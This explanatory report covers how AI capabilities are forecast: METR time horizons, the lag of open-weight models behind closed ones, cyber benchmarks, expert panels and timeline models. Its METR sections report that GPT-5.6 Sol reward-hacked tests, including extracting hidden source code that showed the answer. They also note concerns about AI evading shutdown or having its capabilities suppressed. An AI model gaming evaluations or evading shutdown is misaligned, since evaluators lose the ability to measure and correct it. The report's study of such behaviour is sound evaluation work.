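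The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If there was a single jump, horizons would keep doubling every 4.7 months from the new level and be about 6 times as long after a year. If the doubling time had halved, they would be about 34 times as long. It seems sensible to start from the new level now, since two developers reached it independently, but to keep most of the weight on the old growth rate until later models have taken harder tests.

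### Dating an open-weight model by its rivals

For an open-weight model, a forecaster can use the closed models as an early signal:

expected date = date a closed model first reached the level + lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates the lag from past cases by matching scores. It takes an open model's score on a general index and finds when a closed model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

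Lags for single open models are erratic because closed models improve in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January and a new one scores 60 in May. An open model that scores 50 in June lags by five months, but one that scores 51 lags by only one month, since no closed model reached 51 before May.

Epoch AI smooths this out by calculating a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It compares the models on resampled benchmark data and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model's ECI to be strictly higher. A Mozilla report also found a lag of about four months, according to *China's open-weight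 AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

The rule behind the four-month lag is generous to open models. The average gap in scores over the same period was 8 ECI points, and at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Six or seven months is therefore a better starting estimate of how long an open model will take to catch up fully.

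A daily average also measures something slightly different from the lag at release. If an open model is four months behind on the day it comes out and the next one comes out three months later, the daily lag rises from four months to seven in between and averages 5.5 months.

### Levels that no open model has reached

An open model's lag can be measured only once it has matched a closed model's score. Suppose closed models have reached five score levels, and open models matched three of them after 4, 5 and 6 months. The other two are still unmatched after 7 and 9 months. The three known lags have a median of 5 months, but the other two will be longer than 7 and 9 months, so the median of all five is 6. Leaving out the unmatched levels makes open models seem to catch up faster than they do, and the bias is worst when they have recently started to fall behind.

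Statisticians call such cases censored, and handle them in the same way as patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. If f(t) is the probability density of a lag of t months and F(t) is the probability that the lag is at most t, then

likelihood = product of f(t) over matched levels × product of [1 − F(t)] over unmatched levels

If no open-weight model has matched a leading model's level, that is weak evidence of a long lag at first, but it becomes stronger with each month that passes. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly below the most recent leaders in cyber. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights by 27 July. If Kimi K3 hadn't reached the level of Mythos,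 the lag for that level was longer than 3.6 months, which rules out only very fast catch-up.

### Different lags for different skills

Over most of 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders on UK AISI's cyber tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the more recent lag at 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI has far fewer of these long tests and treats them as weaker evidence.

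DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, falls outside the range on one of the simulated networks. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leader in cyber even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must be more than seven months.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put open-weight models three months behind the leaders in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the cyber scores that the leading closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

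| Published | Source | Skill and models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
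| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models can be closer to the leaders in cyber than in general capability, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. Its overall level was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, while its cyber level was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Lags depend on what each developer trains for, so a lag measured on one company's models may not apply to another's.

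Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers focus more on public ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open models for private tests, and running a model poorly lowers its score.

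### When would an open model match Mythos?

A forecaster in July 2026 could have used published lags between open-weight and leading models to predict when an open-weight model would reach the cyber level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The predicted date would have depended on which lag they used.

| Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general lag, 4 months or 6 under the stricter rule | 7 August or 7 October 2026 |
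| UK AISI's latest cyber lag, 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| UK AISI's cyber lag for 2025, 6 to 10 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |
| UK AISI's latest lag, but followers stay on the old trend | 7 March to 7 June 2027 |

The last row starts from November 2026, when a typical leader would have reached Mythos's level, because Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend. If open models follow that trend 4 to 7 months behind, they reach that level in spring 2027. The other rows assume that followers can copy a sudden jump as quickly as ordinary progress. UK AISI warned in July that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made.

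Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the weights came out on schedule, around 28 August, they trailed Mythos by 4.7 months.

Whether GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level depends on the test. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a benchmark based on real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded fully in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56, a difference chance alone would often produce. On this measure, the forecast of 4 to 7 months was right, and the forecast of spring 2027 was far too late.

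Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) use the results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* to argue that the model's release has made powerful cyber skills available without meaningful safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had itself published a score on ExploitBench, so ExploitBench may be one of the public benchmarks on which open models look their best.

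Broader tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Counting 6 to 7 months back from the end of August leads to late January or February, before Mythos. On the Cyber-ECI, then, GLM-5.3 had not caught up when it came out. (Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch AI published the result, would lead to between mid-March and mid-April, which could just include Mythos.)

The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 long scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Its success rate was therefore at most 23 per cent. Mythos had scored 29 per cent on Irregular's benchmark, although the scenarios may have changed since. Irregular compared GLM-5.3's result with the progress that closed models began to make with GPT-5.2, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

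Models with equal scores may also differ in skill. In a separate test on open-source code, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Closed models do this too, so it distorts the estimated lag only if one group does it more than the other.

The evidence is consistent with a follower that matched part of the jump within five months but not the rest. A forecaster who had specified only "the level of Mythos" could now claim either success or failure. She should have chosen the benchmark and the required score in advance, and decided whether the announcement or the release of the weights would count. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports that UK AISI had warned that open models could "soon" have cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos, but that forecast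 can't be scored because it gives no date.

### What could change the lag

Followers can save time by training on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. TheZvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* describes GLM-5.2 as distilled from Claude. But distillation passes on only what the leader's outputs contain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in cyber. If a leader refuses cyber requests or gives only selected partners access, followers have few examples to learn from, which would make the lag longer in cyber than in subjects where leaders answer freely.

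Knowing that a method works also helps open-weight developers catch up. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after o1-preview. The four-month gap measures how fast a method spread, not how long open models took to match a score.

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a trailing developer can improve once it has a strong base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai credits every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training on the same base. The two models were announced two months apart. On one of Anthropic's internal cyber tests, GLM-5.3 solved 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none. A forecast that extended Z.ai's own record from GLM-5.2 would probably have missed this gain, but one based on the date of Mythos would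 have given some warning.

Limited computing power could widen the gap, though it hasn't prevented open models from catching up so far. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI, less than two points below GPT-5, which was almost six months older. Later jumps in capability may be harder to copy with little compute if they depend on much larger base models.

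The lag looks shorter than it is because Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, which leaves out unreleased ones. If a closed model had reached the level of Mythos inside a company in February, a lag counted from April would be two months too short. April is still the right date for a defender who wants to know how much warning she will get, because she couldn't have used the model before then.

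Open developers can withhold models too. Z.ai's two-week delay barely affects a forecast measured in months, but a developer or a government might decide to keep the next such model closed. The lag distribution should therefore include some probability that no release follows. If that probability is 10 per cent, the chance that an open model has reached the level can never rise above 90 per cent.

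## Forecasts by evaluators, expert panels and timeline modellers

Evaluators sometimes use forecasts built on earlier models to judge safety. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and found a 50 per cent time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released three months earlier. Neither model seemed capable enough to be dangerous. But developers can use a new model internally before outsiders have tested it, so METR also forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months.

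### An upper bound for OpenAI's next models

To estimate a worst case rather than a best guess, METR used a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly draws groups of tasks, single tasks and attempts at random from the existing results, repeating some and leaving out others. Each sample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's past models and a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR extrapolated from that horizon at that rate. It started each extrapolation 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model by then. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the extrapolations.

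This gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound.

Growing from a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes to the April figure of 13 hours 25 minutes takes 2.3 doublings, or roughly one every 90 days between 20 September, 60 days before the release, and mid-April. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's true horizon was 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of its 95 per cent interval, one doubling roughly every 170 days would be enough. The April figure therefore covers either fast growth or an underestimated starting point, but not the combination of a 90-day doubling time and a 5-hour-50-minute start, which would give about 29 hours.

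METR was worried about AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and about AI that can acquire money and computers, defend them and evade shutdown. A model with a horizon below 20 hours would fail more than half the time at jobs that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash game by playing it. A tenfold speed-up would also leave people almost no time to check the work. If reviewing the AI's code takes 15 per cent of the time it would take a person to write it, the speed-up can't exceed 6.7 times, even if the AI writes the code instantly. METR had also seen agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. It concluded that, if the trend held, OpenAI's models posed a very low risk of AI takeover over the next six months.

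METR couldn't rule out a break in the trend. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's capabilities.

The forecast was still better defined than METR's previous one. After testing GPT-5, METR had concluded that further "incremental" development was unlikely to be dangerous, and had defined incremental as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. A larger jump could not have refuted that forecast, even if it proved dangerous, because it would not have counted as incremental. METR acknowledged the circularity and switched to a fixed period of six months, but the exception for breaks in the trend means the problem is only partly fixed.

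### What METR measured afterwards

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 5.7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | None by September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from an AI-generated news report credited to Smith. METR took all these measurements on its enlarged set of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the forecast.

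The OpenAI models that METR measured had time horizons well below 13 hours 25 minutes. But GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, within the six months, and METR still listed it in September as a model without a time horizon. On Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, it scored very close to the early version of Mythos, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. GPT-5.5 may have passed the April figure, though cyber skills are only a rough guide to performance on METR's other tasks.

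The Mythos result shows how much the choice of source models mattered, though it doesn't count against METR, which made no forecast for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Starting from that figure, with everything else unchanged, would have raised the April forecast from 13 to about 24 hours, above METR's limit of 20. A forecast of what any company might develop should start from the best model available, whichever company made it.

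Estimating the growth rate from several years of models worked better than relying on the latest gain alone. The small gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implies that the time horizon doubles every 14 months. At that rate, GPT-5.4 would have had a time horizon of 3.2 hours, little more than half of what METR found.

### When cheating decides the result

METR counts reward hacking, or cheating, as failure. This made only a modest difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and reviewers confirmed that 14 of them were cheating. The choice made a far bigger difference for later models.

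| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | About 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours | Over 23 |

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated gave a horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest of METR's three estimates is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and below that of Mythos. METR didn't consider any of the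 three a robust measurement.

METR used the long-term trend and OpenAI's other benchmark scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. Bayesian reasoning recommends relying on such prior evidence when a measurement is very uncertain. Suppose the earlier models had suggested a horizon of 10 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 25. Combining that prior with the estimate of 71 hours and its very wide interval gives about 11 hours. The measurement barely changes the forecast, so any mistake in the prior remains.

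### Forecasts from a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them how long the best 80 per cent time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

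On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The record had already passed the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

The experts' median almost exactly matches an extrapolation of the old trend. With METR's long-run doubling time of 212 days, a record of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to 3.5 hours by 31 December. A doubling time of four months would give 6.4 hours. The panellists may not have calculated anything, but their forecasts reflect little of the faster growth since 2024.

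One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to start from a familiar number and adjust it too little. The record of 1.5 hours was out of date as a guide to the best models, because Anthropic had announced Mythos two weeks before the survey opened. Barry used Anthropic's benchmark index to forecast an 80 per cent horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos. This was too high, but it shows that public information pointed to a large jump.

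Caution was also reasonable, because the slower rate described six years of models, the faster one described only about two, and nobody knew whether the faster growth would last. The panel's forecast for the end of 2026 is therefore defensible.

The answers to another question are harder to defend. Experts gave 2030 as the median year in which a model would reach an 80 per cent horizon of 8 hours, while superforecasters expected 2028 and the public 2037. If the record stood at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, reaching 8 hours in 2030 would take 1.2 doublings, at about two and a half to three years each. Medians from two questions don't have to be consistent, since different panellists can be in the middle each time, and a panellist who fears that progress will stall will give a late date. But a slowdown this sharp needs a reason beyond distrust of the recent trend, because even the old trend,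 starting from Mythos, reaches 8 hours in early 2027.

Caution should widen a forecast more than it lowers the median. A panellist who doubted the faster trend could have kept a median of 3.4 hours and still given a 25 per cent chance of a result above 6 hours. The medians don't show how many panellists did this. With the full distributions, one could check how often results fall above the panellists' 90th percentiles. If that happens much more than 10 per cent of the time across many unrelated questions, the forecasts are too low or too narrow, whatever the panellists' reasons.

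Neither experts nor superforecasters are consistently more cautious. Experts expected slightly slower progress than superforecasters on time horizons. But in an earlier survey, experts tended to expect more progress when the two groups disagreed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Even people who work on these measurements can expect too little progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calls the software forecasts she had made a month earlier much too conservative. When she made them, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In February METR published an initial figure of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the forecasters in Epoch AI's survey overestimated the best SWE-bench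 Verified score for 2025.

Given later results, the panel's medians for 2026 are probably too low. Faisal reports that on METR's new tasks from November, GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week. If that means a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, and the 80 per cent horizon is a seventh as long, as was typical on the older tasks, then the 80 per cent horizon is nearly 6 hours. Because the tasks have changed, whether this result should count depends on the question's exact wording.

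### Dating the automation of programming

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to predict an event further in the future. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The method in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) begins with a simple extrapolation of METR's chart:

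time remaining = number of doublings needed × doubling time

The full model makes time horizons depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Growth can then slow if chips, investment or energy run short, and speed up as AI does more of the research. The model also lets each doubling become easier than the last. The group reasons that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards.

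Two of the main parameters, the current horizon and the current doubling time, come fairly directly from past models. The forecaster has to guess what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and has little data on how much easier successive doublings will get. It is also unclear how much AI already speeds up AI research.

The model runs many simulations, each with a doubling time drawn from a probability distribution. Reaching an 80 per cent horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) from the 1.5 hours of April 2026 takes 10.4 doublings. If the doubling time stays constant, this takes 2.6 years in a simulation that draws three months and 5.2 years in one that draws six months. An error in the doubling time therefore shifts the forecast date about ten times as far as it would in a forecast only one doubling ahead.

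In April 2026 two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, revised their estimates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

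The simple formula gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. The table starts from a horizon of 1.5 hours. For illustration, the last column assumes that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Doubling time now | Horizon needed | Months, constant doubling time | Months, doublings get faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 66 | 39 |
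| 4 months | 3 years | 48 | 29 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 42 | 27 |

In both columns, the shorter doubling time accounts for most of the change. Lifland's revision also suggests this, since his date moved about as far with no change reported in the update to the horizon he requires. The table also shows that Kokotajlo's forecast depends on growth speeding up. A constant doubling time of four months from April 2026 leads to October 2029, more than a year after his median.

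### New data or a new model

The update gives three reasons for the shorter doubling time, only one of which is new models. The first is that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend seen since 2024. The second is that METR's larger task set showed faster growth than the old one, mostly for models METR had already measured. The third is further analysis of existing results.

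Kokotajlo shortened the required horizon on judgement, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. The model therefore brought his date forward in two ways, by supporting faster growth and by lowering the target. This is reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, but otherwise he counted the same evidence twice.

Changes to the model itself have had larger effects. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full automation of programming three to five years later, mainly because it changed how it modelled the automation of AI research. The group says these modelling changes affected its views more than new data did. The April 2026 revision, which was mostly about data, reversed only part of that shift.

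The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. In December 2025 Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. (The April update gives his earlier median as early 2032.) He had similarly moved the previous model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. His adjustment applies to the whole calculation, since an omission from the formula would go undetected even with perfect data on past models.

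### Whether the faster growth will last

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues that the fast growth in time horizons is probably temporary. Horizons had risen about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and the post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending.

If part of the recent progress came from a one-off change in how developers used their compute, an estimate based on those years exaggerates what each later increase in compute will achieve. This objection is separate from slower growth in compute, which the AI Futures Project's model already includes. In the simple formula, if the four-month doubling time lasts one more year and then returns to seven months, reaching a horizon of one working year takes 64 months instead of 42. The forecast date could therefore be almost two years later,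 a larger change than the April revision, which brought Kokotajlo's date forward.

The AI Futures Project defends extrapolating METR's trend for at least the next few years, arguing that METR's benchmark is the best available for the purpose and that trend extrapolation has generally done better than intuition alone. It also expects AI's contribution to AI research to speed up growth. This counters the claim that growth must slow, but doesn't show how much of the growth since 2024 was a one-off gain. *METR Time Horizons* still describes the current rate as suggestive of short timelines, and gives a median of three years to human-level AI.

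The doubling time can be checked before forecast dates in 2028 or 2030 arrive. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a four-month doubling time gives 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, and the earlier estimate of 5.5 months gives 29. Faisal's report of about a working week fits the shorter doubling time better, but the support is weak because the starting figure has a very wide interval and the tasks have changed.

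The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier. By then the group was also using uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers' work) and AI companies' revenue. In April it had written that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better evidence than time horizons. Uplift is closer to what the group wants to predict, so forecasting from it requires fewer guesses about what a given time horizon means in practice.

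### Forecasting without earlier systems

For an event with no precedent, such as the first AI that can do everything people can, it is unclear even which data to use. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which he published in 2021 while at Open Philanthropy, use the record of other research fields and the number of failed attempts so far. If each year of AI research since 1956 counts as one trial, the forecaster uses how often ambitious research fields reach their goals to choose f, the probability that the first trial succeeds. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(1/f + n). Davidson's middle value for f was 1 in 300, which after 65 failures gives 1 in 365 for the next year and about 4 per cent for the 16 years to 2036. Trials can also be defined as increases in the number of researchers or in computing power, which raises the probability because both have grown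 quickly. Including these trials, his central estimate for 2036 was about 8 per cent. The method deliberately ignores how capable current models are. GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra both count only as failures to reach the goal, so a forecaster who thinks the progress between them is informative has to add that evidence separately.
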